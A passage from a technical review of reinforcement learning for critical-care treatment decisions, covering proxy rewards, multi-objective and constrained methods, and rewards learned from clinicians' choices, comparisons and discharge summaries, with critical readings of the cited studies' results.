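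However, a cap on blood pressure does not restrict how the treatment raises it. The 546C88 protocol already had an upper limit of 90 mm Hg. In Watson and colleagues' trial, both groups kept a median MAP of at least 70, so a reward based on reaching 65 would have been about the same for both. Adding a penalty for norepinephrine use, which seems a sensible precaution, would have favoured 546C88 because the drug reduced the need for other vasopressors.

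### Staying close to clinicians

The proxy was reliable under usual care, so a policy that stays near usual care should be safer. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a version of this:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both improvements are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is r, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each combination of state and treatment. If the new policy visits only half of the base policy's combinations, each twice as often, D is 1. If r is 0.8, the square root is then 0.6, so the average proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any benefit to the patient.

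Keeping a policy's doses close to the base policy's is not enough to protect the patient. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each five-minute step lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range over many steps. The table shows the true reward for health, in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
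|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, close to the base policy in doses | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, close in both states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Staying close in both states and doses closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method's result at its best penalty strength, which they could identify only because the simulator supplied the true reward. The theorem recommends a strength, but calculating it requires r, the proxy's correlation with the true goal, which nobody can measure until that goal has been written down.

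Stopping training early is another way to stay close. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping point for developers who can bound how far the proxy differs from the true reward. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within that bound would begin to fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise, so it can give up real benefits.

Offline learning restricts the policy in a similar way. No doctor in ordinary records gave 546C88, so a policy trained on those records could not have recommended it. But offline learning does not correct the objective. When Drudi and colleagues added blood pressure to their reward, the policy chose high vasopressor doses much more often, all of them within the range doctors had used.

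The restriction can also hide a bad reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline methods learned good, safe policies even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true one. The methods avoided unfamiliar situations, and the data happened to cover mostly good behaviour. A sensible-looking clinical policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward is sensible. Intensive care records contain many patients who did badly on familiar doses, so staying within the records protects patients less.

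### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a program should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than take it literally. In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not mention. Rewards that penalize lava and rewards that ignore it would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot treats both as possible and goes around the lava.

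The method gives each candidate set of weights w a probability proportional to

P(w) × e^(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone wrote the reward. The vector φ holds the average results of optimizing the written reward in the designer's original setting, such as hours of low pressure and number of kidney injuries, and w·φ is their value under the candidate weights. β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't gain probability just by giving everything a high score.

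This would help with a drug like 546C88. Suppose the developers wrote a reward for MAP alone, using records in which blood flow never changed much. We then can't tell from the records whether the developers cared about flow. If a new drug raises pressure and cuts flow, it scores well under some candidate rewards and very badly under others, so a risk-averse program would avoid it.

The method is less useful for the conflict between blood pressure and the kidneys, because that conflict already appears in the records. If the developers had cared a lot about kidneys, a reward for MAP alone would have been a poor choice in the original setting. The method therefore infers that they probably cared little, when they may have forgotten to include kidneys in the reward. In their work on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly note that inverse reward design assumes the written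 reward already leads to nearly optimal behaviour, which was not true in their glucose task.

Caution is also hard to define when every dose carries some risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, one of which is to choose the action with the best worst-case reward. For the patient with three possible doses, suppose that the candidates count an AKI as bad as either 10 or 40 hours of low pressure. The worst-case penalty can be expressed in hours or in kidney injuries:

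| Vasopressor dose | Worst case, in hours of low pressure | Worst case, in kidney injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 15 | 0.60 |
| High | 16 | 0.40 |

The cautious choice is the low dose in the first column and the high dose in the second, although both columns use the same two candidate rewards and the same risks. Measuring each dose against a reference treatment, another option on the list, removes this dependence on units. If usual care is the middle dose, the low dose scores worse than usual care under one candidate reward and the high dose scores worse under the other, so the program stays with the middle dose. It departs from usual care only when the change scores better under every candidate reward, so it recommends nothing new where clinicians disagree about priorities.

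## Keeping several objectives separate instead of adding them up

To avoid fixing the balance between blood pressure and kidney protection before training, developers can have the algorithm keep a separate score for each goal and let someone choose the balance later. They can also set a limit on one goal and have the algorithm improve the other within that limit.

### Pareto-optimal treatments

A vector-valued reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. For the patient with three possible doses, one number scores the hours with a MAP below 65 mm Hg and the other scores AKI, so each dose's Q-value is also a list of two numbers. The Bellman equation takes the maximum Q-value over the doses, but these lists may have no single maximum, because the dose that is best for blood pressure may be worst for the kidneys.

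The algorithm can still rule out some doses. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it. The middle dose (three hours of low pressure, 30% risk of AKI) would dominate a dose that led to four hours of low pressure and a 35% risk. The low, middle and high doses are all Pareto-optimal, because among them less time at low pressure comes with a higher risk of AKI.

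A weighted sum counts each hour of low pressure as equal to some amount of AKI risk, w. No value of w selects the middle dose, because that dose beats the low dose only when w is above 0.05 and the high dose only when w is below about 0.033. On a graph of AKI risk against hours of low pressure, the middle dose lies just above the straight line between the low and high doses, which passes through 28% at three hours.

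Weighted sums can rule out a moderate treatment because of a very small shortfall. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give an example with two objectives. One extreme treatment scores 1 on the first and 9 on the second, another scores 9 and 1, and a moderate treatment scores 4.9 on both. Whatever the weights, at least one extreme treatment scores higher than the moderate one, because the two extremes average 5 on each objective.

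This limit disappears if the policy may choose at random. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that every Pareto-optimal policy is then best for some weighted sum, and *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) adds that the policies found by weighted sums are enough to construct all the others. If 60% of patients like the invented one were given the low dose and 40% the high dose, they would average three hours of low pressure and a 28% risk of AKI, which is better than the middle dose. But no patient would have three hours of low pressure, because most would have five and the rest none. An anaesthetist who thinks five hours is too dangerous for anyone would still want the middle dose, and few would want to tell a family that the treatment was chosen at random.

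### The best treatment for every weight

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, keep the weighted sum but leave the weight open. With two rewards, they define

r = (1 − δ) × r₀ + δ × r₁

and calculate the best treatment for every δ from 0 to 1 at once. At the last decision, the Q-value of each treatment is a straight line in δ, so the algorithm only has to find which line is highest where. One of their examples has four treatments, here labelled A to D:

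| Treatment | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 1 | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

The highest value as a function of δ is a line with two bends. For the preceding decision, the algorithm averages these bent lines over the possible next states, adds the immediate reward and again takes the highest line at each δ. An average of bent lines is another bent line, so the method stays exact, but the bends accumulate. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's conference poster on the method, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, reports about 3,000 bends for a dataset with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions. The theoretical worst case was 15 million bends. The calculation took 6.55 seconds.

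The result is a range of weights for each treatment, which a doctor can put into words. The poster gives the example of choosing one treatment if you would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of better functioning. For the invented patient, the advice would switch from the low dose to the high one at a weight of four percentage points of AKI risk per hour of low pressure. An anaesthetist whose own weight is about four can see that the two doses are nearly tied and decide on other grounds, such as cost.

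Neural networks can also take the weight as an input. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained three such methods to balance survival and a short stay, using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care database. They compared these methods with three baselines meant for equal weights and used two ways of estimating each policy's performance at 11 weights.

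The two estimates give conflicting results. When only survival counted, one put the best adjustable method at 0.913 and a fixed conservative Q-learning policy at 0.883, but the confidence interval for the first figure was 0.62 wide. The other put the adjustable method at 0.529, below the best fixed policy at 0.574. The first kind of estimate also gave the conservative policy 0.883 at all 11 weights. This requires its scores for survival and length of stay to match to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if the estimate depended on many patients.

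Bansal and Sharma conclude that clinicians can change an adjustable policy's priorities without retraining it. This is convenient, but the results don't establish that patients would do better. Bansal and Sharma report only returns, so it is unclear how much the treatment changes when a clinician adjusts the weight.

### Preferences that change during treatment

The exact method assumes the decision-maker keeps the same weight throughout, but a patient who has lived with a drug's side effects for six months may care about them more than before. Lizotte and Laber drop this assumption and keep Pareto-optimal treatments that no weighted sum would select.

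Lizotte and Laber's algorithm starts at the last decision, where it fits a separate regression for each reward and keeps every treatment that is Pareto-optimal for the patient's state. At the decision before, a treatment's value depends on which of those the patient will choose later, so the algorithm calculates a separate set of Q-values for each possible rule for making that choice. In one branch of their data, there were more than 10¹²⁴ such rules. Lizotte and Laber considered only those that ordinary fitted Q-iteration could have produced from some single reward, which left 1,213. Even with this restriction, the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

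They tested the method on CATIE, a trial of 1,460 people with schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five drugs chosen at random, and those who stopped it could move to a second drug, also chosen at random. Random assignment makes comparing treatments much fairer than it is with intensive care records. The rewards were fewer symptoms and a lower body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain. The table shows how many of the five drugs the method kept as options for the first decision.

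| Rule for keeping a drug | Average number kept | States with a drug removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed weight | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto-optimal for at least one way of choosing later | 4.14 | 68% |
| The same, ignoring small differences | 4.30 | 55% |
| Ignoring small differences, for every way of choosing later | 2.56 | 100% |

With fixed weights, the more moderate drugs were dropped from the recommendations for much of the patient population in favor of olanzapine, which is better for symptoms, and ziprasidone, which is better for weight. The last rule protects patients whose priorities change, because it keeps a drug as an option only if no later choice among the recommended treatments would make it a clearly inferior first treatment.

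"Small" meant a difference of less than 2.5 percentile points, which is itself a value judgement. Ignoring small differences also creates a logical problem. Suppose differences of up to 0.5 don't matter, and three treatments score 4.9 and 4.9, 3 and 5.2, and 1.8 and 5.6 on two objectives. The first treatment beats the second because it is much better on the first objective and only 0.3 worse on the second. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the first does not beat the third, which is 0.7 better on the second objective. If only the first and third were available, both would remain, but adding the second would remove the third. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by using a stricter rule to eliminate treatments and attaching a warning to those that only the looser rule would remove.

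They argue that if two rules are both acceptable, the one that leaves more choice is better. That is hard to accept when the menu contains an average of 4.14 of the five drugs, because less than one drug has been excluded. The rules also ignore statistical uncertainty in the Q-values, so a drug may be included or excluded by chance.

*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) adapted the algorithm to hospital stays with 24 or more hourly decisions by removing dominated actions more aggressively. It used 6,060 admissions from MIMIC-III to decide when to order four blood tests. The reward had four parts: whether organ failure was worsening, whether treatment followed the test, how much new information the test gave, and the test's cost.

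A menu containing both "test" and "don't test" doesn't help a clinician decide, so Cheng and colleagues reduced it to a single recommendation. Their policy orders a test only if testing is better on every objective, with some slack allowed on cost. Without slack it would rarely order a test, because testing usually looks worse on cost. They set the slack, which acts much like a weight, so that the policy recommended about as many tests as clinicians had ordered in the training data.

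On the test data, the policy ordered 44% fewer white blood cell counts and 27% fewer lactate tests than clinicians did. But when the policy recommended several tests in a row and clinicians ordered none in between, Cheng and colleagues counted only the first. Since they had matched the totals during training, much of the reduction probably comes from this counting rule.

### Pruning before optimizing survival

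Sometimes one outcome clearly matters most and the other measurements are useful mainly as early feedback. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) uses those measurements to discard doses, then chooses among the rest by survival alone.

In the first stage, the algorithm learns a separate Q-value for each of five rewards. One is survival, and the other four are changes in the SOFA score and in lactate over one and two time steps. The algorithm then draws many random weightings of these rewards. For each weighting, it picks a dose at random, favouring those with high weighted Q-values. In each state, it then removes the doses it never picked. In the second stage, conservative Q-learning looks for the best remaining dose using the AI Clinician's ±100 reward for 90-day survival.

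A simulated sepsis task shows why this might help. When Shirali and colleagues added the intermediate signals directly to the reward, raising the signals' weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced the return of ordinary Q-learning from 2 to −8. With pruning, performance stayed stable across weights.

They also applied the method to 20,912 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

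| Pruning | Average number of doses left | Clinician's dose still available |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 95% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49% |

Strict pruning gave the highest estimated return, 66, compared with 35 for the best version of conservative Q-learning without pruning and about 52 for clinicians. The standard errors were 19 and 21, so the advantage over clinicians could easily be due to chance. Pruning made almost no difference on a second measure, how well the Q-values separated patients who died from those who survived.

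In about half of cases, strict pruning also removed the dose the clinician chose. Shirali and colleagues say that pruning mostly removes extreme doses and "incoherent" combinations, such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid. But in ARISE FLUIDS, patients given less fluid and earlier vasopressors did about as well as the others, so a combination that is unusual in the records is not necessarily a mistake.

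The method suits a problem with one main goal. It treats SOFA and lactate as imperfect signs of whether a patient will survive, but kidney function matters to patients in itself. If developers used kidney function only to prune doses, it would not affect the choice among the remaining ones.

### Offering doses that are nearly as good

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) start from a single reward but learn a set-valued policy, which returns a set of doses. They reason that many doses may give a patient nearly the same chance of survival, so a clinician can choose among them for reasons the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

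The designer chooses a margin ζ, such as 5%. A dose joins the menu if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where V*(s) is the value of the best possible treatment from that state. The subtle part is the Q-value on the left. If it assumed perfect treatment later, the clinician could lose 5% now, another 5% at the next step and so on. Over 18 four-hour steps, only about 40% of the best value might remain. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate Q(s, a) on the assumption that the clinician will always pick the worst dose on later menus. They proved that this gives a unique, valid menu if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis model met neither condition.

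They trained it on records from 20,940 patients in MIMIC-III, again with 25 doses and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. At a margin of 5%, half the states had more than one dose on the menu. The estimated value was 3% or 8% below that of the best single-dose policy, depending on the estimator. States with a better outlook had longer menus, perhaps because the choice of dose matters less for stable patients.

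Many menus contained doses with similar amounts of fluid or vasopressor, as one would hope, but some paired very high doses of both with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either option led to similar outcomes. Alternatively, the model may have grouped different kinds of patients together, since doctors give no treatment both to patients who no longer need it and to patients for whom they consider it futile. A clinician could learn little from the menu about which explanation applied.

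The loss of survival that a 5% margin allows also depends on how the designer scales the reward. On the ±100 scale, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, ignoring discounting, so the margin is 4.5 reward points, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the same margin allows a loss of 4.75 percentage points. For a patient with a 60% chance of survival, the allowed losses are 0.5 percentage points on the first scale and 3 on the second. Stating the margin directly in percentage points of survival would avoid this dependence on scale.

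### Setting a limit on one quantity

Constrained learning improves one objective while keeping another within a limit. For the invented patient, for example, a rule that minimizes the risk of AKI with no more than three hours of low pressure selects the middle dose. The designer must specify whether the limit applies to each patient or to the average, because a three-hour limit on the average would allow the 60/40 lottery between the low and high doses.

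A small change in a limit can affect the choice of treatment as much as a small change in a weight. Lowering the limit from 3 hours to 2.9 rules out the middle dose and raises the patient's risk of AKI from 30% to 40%. Clinicians may still find a limit easier to discuss, since "no more than three hours below 65" refers to something they can see on a monitor.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sepsis. The reward depends on the SOFA score, and lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L. The policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check, with a fixed maximum number of checks.

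Lactate can cross the limit between checks, so the method requires a safety margin at each check that is large enough to cover the likely change before the next. The theory divides the permitted risk among the intervals. Two things can go wrong in each interval. The patient may start it without enough margin, or lactate may change more than expected. If developers accept a 5% chance of breaking the limit during a course with eight intervals, they can allow each of these failures a probability of only about 0.3% per interval.

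The experiments used a simulator of one representative patient, built from MIMIC-III data, with a constant margin instead of the calculated one. The table compares a constrained algorithm (CPO) with an unconstrained one (SAC). Each row covers 500 simulated courses of eight intervals each, and the share within the limit is measured only from hour 20 onward.

| Algorithm | Timing of checks | Within lactate limit | Average SOFA | Average lactate |
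|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Chosen by the policy | 100% | 7.85 | 6.23 |
| Constrained | Evenly spaced | 0.6% | 8.15 | 8.53 |
| Unconstrained | Chosen by the policy | 25.8% | 8.92 | 6.60 |
| Unconstrained | Evenly spaced | 0% | 8.25 | 8.24 |

The second row shows that including a limit in the training problem did not guarantee that the policy would stay within it. The first and third rows have similar average lactate but very different shares within the limit, so the average alone would not have shown the violations. The constrained policy also had the lowest SOFA score, so the limit did not worsen the main objective in this simulator.

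Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is far above the usual threshold of 2 mmol/L, and that mortality is much higher above 4 mmol/L. The best policy's average of 6.23 mmol/L counts as safe under this limit but would alarm most clinicians. Wang and colleagues also call the SOFA differences modest and do not know whether patients would notice them.

### Who should set the trade-off?

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that a single hand-built reward puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". The engineers must guess what the decision-makers want and how each weight will change the policy. Hayes and colleagues add that separate scores make disagreements easier to understand. If a system reports only that the low dose is 0.02 worse, an anaesthetist cannot tell why. If it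 reports five hours of low pressure and a 20% risk of AKI, the anaesthetist can object that the risk estimate is wrong, or accept it and give the kidneys more weight.

The methods differ in how much they leave open:

| Method | Set in advance | Left to the clinician or patient |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight (Lizotte and colleagues) | The objectives and their scales | One weight for the whole course |
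| Pareto menu (Lizotte and Laber) | The objectives and which differences are too small to matter | A choice at each decision |
| Pruning (Shirali and colleagues) | The main outcome, the range of weights and the strictness | Whether to follow the recommended dose |
| Set-valued policy (Tang and colleagues) | The reward and the margin | A choice among nearly equal doses |
| Constrained learning (Wang and colleagues) | The limit and the outcome to improve | Whether to follow the recommended treatment |

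Designers have some influence under every method because they choose the objectives. Bansal and Sharma, for example, chose length of stay. A shorter stay frees a bed for another patient, so shifting weight from survival to length of stay is a form of rationing. A hospital or health service should make that decision openly, rather than leaving doctors to set the weight for each patient.

Patients have the strongest claim to decide trade-offs between harms to themselves. A patient under anaesthesia or in septic shock usually cannot answer questions, but someone facing planned surgery can talk to the anaesthetist beforehand. The questions have to be about outcomes that patients can imagine. A patient may have a view on dialysis compared with a stroke but is unlikely to have one on an hour at a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg, so a clinician still has to estimate the harm that pressure is likely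 to cause.

Clinicians know the individual case, but letting them decide how to weigh the objectives preserves the variation between doctors that made their doses unreliable as labels. Guideline bodies can consult patients and already issue limits, such as a MAP of 65 mm Hg, but one number has to serve very different people. Guideline bodies could reasonably set outer limits and let the patient and clinician choose within them.

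### Does a menu just hand the problem back?

A menu that lists four of five drugs leaves the doctor with almost the same hard choice as before. This is a bigger problem in an operating theatre, where a model with 15-minute steps would produce 24 menus in six hours, and the anaesthetist would have to consider each one while the patient's blood pressure is falling. A busy anaesthetist would probably pick the usual dose every time, so the system would not change treatment.

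Defenders of menus can answer that a single recommended dose also depends on a choice between objectives, made through a weight that the doctor may never have seen. A good menu removes any dose that is worse than another on every objective and gives the estimated consequences of the rest, so the doctor can decide which objectives matter most without also having to guess the risks.

That answer depends on accurate estimates, and none of these studies tested whether doctors make better decisions when shown a menu. The problem of time is easier to solve. The patient and anaesthetist could agree on a weight or a limit before the operation. The software could then recommend one dose at each step and alert the anaesthetist only when two very different doses are nearly tied.

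## Learning the reward from clinicians' choices, comparisons and written criteria

Developers who don't want to set the balance between goals themselves can try to learn it from clinicians. They can infer it from the treatments clinicians chose, ask clinicians which of two patients' courses went better, or have physicians write down what a good answer contains. None of these methods requires anyone to decide how many points of kidney risk an hour of low blood pressure is worth. The anaesthetists still disagree about that trade-off, so it matters whether a method resolves their disagreement or builds it into the reward.

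### Inferring goals from treatment choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the decisions of presumed experts and looks for a reward under which those decisions would be best.

For the patient with three possible doses, the penalty for each dose was the risk of AKI plus w for each hour of low pressure, and the best dose switched from low to high at w = 0.04. An anaesthetist who chooses the low dose shows only that their w is below 0.04. If the same anaesthetist gives the high dose to a patient whose switching point is 0.03, their w must be between 0.03 and 0.04. Choices for enough patients with different switching points would narrow the range further.

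This works only if the algorithm is given the effects the anaesthetist expected from each dose, which hospital records don't contain. Suppose the anaesthetist believes that the high dose adds 10 percentage points of AKI risk instead of 20. Their switching point is then 0.02, so choosing the high dose shows only that w is above 0.02. An algorithm that assumes 20 points will infer that w is above 0.04, and so treat a lower estimate of the drug's risk as a strong concern about blood pressure.

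Even with known beliefs, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all treatments equally good, so it fits anything a doctor does. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding potential-based shaping. Algorithms therefore need further assumptions. A common one, which Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied to intensive care, is that clinicians choose better treatments more often, but not always:

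probability of dose a = e^(α × Q(s, a)) / (sum of e^(α × Q) over all doses)

The number α represents how consistently clinicians pursue their goals. At α = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high α they almost always choose the best dose.

When clinicians have different goals, this assumption again counts the minority's preference as error. Of the ten anaesthetists in the discussion of labels, seven choose the low dose and three the high dose. If we leave out the middle dose, the formula reproduces this 70:30 split when α × (0.20 − 5w) is about 0.85. That makes w 0.023 if α is 10 and 0.038 if α is 100, and either value leads to recommending the low dose. The model treats all ten as sharing the same priorities and making a mistake three times in ten.

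### An early test on ventilated patients

Yu, Liu and Zhao tried to infer what doctors care about when they take patients off a ventilator and choose the dose of propofol, a sedative. They divided 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database, into ten-minute steps. At each step, a policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give. The reward had seven terms based on guidelines at a Pennsylvania hospital, and the algorithm had to find the weight of each term.

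| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with unsuitable oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Staying on it | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

The researchers concluded that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to limiting time on the ventilator. But a policy trained with seven equal weights chose the same combined treatment as the doctors in 53.5% of steps, almost as often as the policy trained with the inferred weights (53.9%). The doctors' behaviour alone could hardly distinguish the two rewards, although the inferred one gives staying on the ventilator 14 times the weight of going back on it and the other treats them equally. Policies trained with three random sets of weights matched the doctors only 14% to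 24% of the time.

The inferred weights are also hard to believe. If they penalize staying on the ventilator, they penalize reintubation, a serious setback, no more than a few extra minutes of ventilation. The printed formula, however, adds the "staying on" term instead of subtracting it, which would make its weight of 0.28 a bonus for longer ventilation.

Most of the agreement on ventilation is uninformative. Both policies matched the doctors' ventilator decisions more than 99% of the time, but a rule that left the ventilator as it was would probably match as often, because the test patients had an average of over 1,000 steps each and changed ventilator status only occasionally. The method depends on learning from good decisions, but on propofol the inferred reward matched 44.5% of doses in the cases that Yu and colleagues classed as expert care, and 63.4% in patients who had gone on the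 ventilator more than once, whose care they classed as non-expert.

The study also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the learned reward cannot reflect how much doctors will risk to prevent a death.

### Comparing completed courses

A treatment choice combines what a doctor wants with what the doctor expects. If clinicians instead look at two completed courses and say which went better, they don't have to predict anything. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

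P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the return of course A, the sum of its rewards. If two courses have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if its return is higher by 1, and to 95% if its return is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward to make people's expressed preferences as probable as possible.

This is ordinary supervised learning, with "A went better" or "B went better" as the label. People label outcomes they can see instead of doses whose alternatives nobody observed.

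Comparing thousands of courses by hand would take clinicians a long time. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses text that doctors have already written, the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course:

1. Sudden or early death that different care might have prevented
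2. Death after a long or irreversible decline
3. Survival with severe lasting harm, such as new dependence on dialysis, or discharge to a hospice
4. Survival with partial recovery
5. Survival with good recovery

The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment.

The researchers then formed pairs of patients with different scores and trained a neural network to assign a reward to each four-hour step. For a pair in which A has the higher score, the penalty is

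w × ln(1 + e^(m − (R(A) − R(B))))

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. The weight w is the gap between the two scores multiplied by both relevance scores, so a pair scored 5 and 2 counts three times as much as an equally relevant pair scored 5 and 4. The margin m also grows with the gap, which pushes the returns of courses with very different scores further apart.

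### How well the scores agreed with clinicians

Three clinicians on the research team, all from one Singapore hospital, scored 150 of the summaries on the same five-level scale. Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same score 73.6% of the time, and the language model matched a clinician 72.2% of the time. The researchers emphasise a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.917 between clinicians and 0.910 between the model and clinicians.

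These κ values are high largely because of the scale. Patients who died can score only 1 or 2, and survivors only 3 to 5, so a rater who knows whether the patient lived is already close to the right score. Suppose two raters agreed on who died but tossed a coin to choose between 1 and 2 for deaths and between 4 and 5 for survivors. At the study's death rate of about 15%, their κ would be about 0.82, although they would agree exactly only half the time. The actual raters did better, and the 73.6% describes their agreement more clearly than the 0.917 does.

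Clinicians agreed less on relevance, giving matching scores 51.8% of the time (κ = 0.684). These scores determine how much each pair of patients counts.

The clinicians also didn't choose the order of the five levels. According to the language model's instructions, new, lasting dialysis "strongly favors Score 3", which ranks it as better than any death. The scale can't represent the preferences of a patient who would rather die than live on dialysis.

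### Comparing the learned reward with standard ones

The researchers used the same algorithm, conservative Q-learning, to train policies on four rewards: the learned reward, survival alone, the SOFA and lactate formula, and the NEWS2 early warning score. For each policy, they measured the distance between patients' actual doses and the recommended ones, then tested whether patients with greater distances did worse, adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity at the start. The table shows the change in outcome for each standard deviation increase in this distance.

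| Reward | Odds of death in hospital | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

The learned reward did about as well as the survival reward on mortality, and its policy was more strongly associated with faster recovery, consistent with a reward that distinguishes good survival from bad. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and retrained, the resulting reward had almost no correlation with any outcome, so the summaries contributed information.

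They also tested the method on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, training new policies on the Amsterdam records but using a reward trained on the Boston data without adjusting it. The policy from the learned reward again had the strongest association with days free of organ support, at −0.59 compared with −0.52 for the survival reward, but here the confidence intervals overlapped.

The researchers stress that these are associations, and the last row of the table supports that caution. Random doses contain no medical knowledge, yet patients treated less like the random policy came out of shock four hours sooner. In Amsterdam, they had 27% higher odds of death. This is probably because distance from a policy partly measures how much treatment the patient got. A patient who needed no drugs is further from a random dose, on average, than one who got a medium dose.

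The same problem could make the learned reward look better than it is. Its policy recommended little treatment for less ill patients, so the patients whose treatment differed most from its recommendations would often be those who got a lot. Each standard deviation of distance from the policy was associated with 61 ml more fluid per four-hour step, compared with about 17 ml for the survival and SOFA–lactate policies. Patients who deteriorate after admission get more treatment and do worse, and adjusting for their condition at the start doesn't remove this confounding.

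Confounding can also affect the reward. The network bases the reward on both the dose and the patient's condition, and each training pair compares two different patients. If sicker patients got higher doses, the network can learn that high doses are bad. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, the learned reward fell as doses rose. That may be medically sound, but confounding would produce the same pattern even if the drugs were harmless. A survival reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the outcome, although the Q-values calculated from it can still be confounded.

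### Intensivists' preferences and ventilator settings

Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in October 2026. It learns from recorded patient courses and incorporates intensivists' preferences. Its developers built it with data from 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

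Nobody assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, discusses this limitation in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when the patient is easy to manage, and such patients come off the ventilator sooner anyway. A separate estimate from the recorded data also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it measured performance by the study's own reward. If that reward reflects intensivists' preferences, the estimate shows how well the policy satisfies those preferences, which may or may not benefit patients.

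Combining several doctors' preferences into one reward creates the same difficulty as combining their choices. If 70% of doctors prefer course A to course B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a return about 0.85 higher, whether all the doctors were unsure or 70% strongly preferred A and 30% strongly preferred B.

Some systems avoid this by keeping each person's preferences separate. The system in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) keeps a preference profile for each clinician, covering twelve categories such as small steps versus assertive changes, or protecting the lungs versus improving oxygen levels. It updates the profile only after the clinician accepts a setting. A doctor will probably find its suggestions more agreeable, but two doctors on consecutive shifts could get different advice about the same patient.

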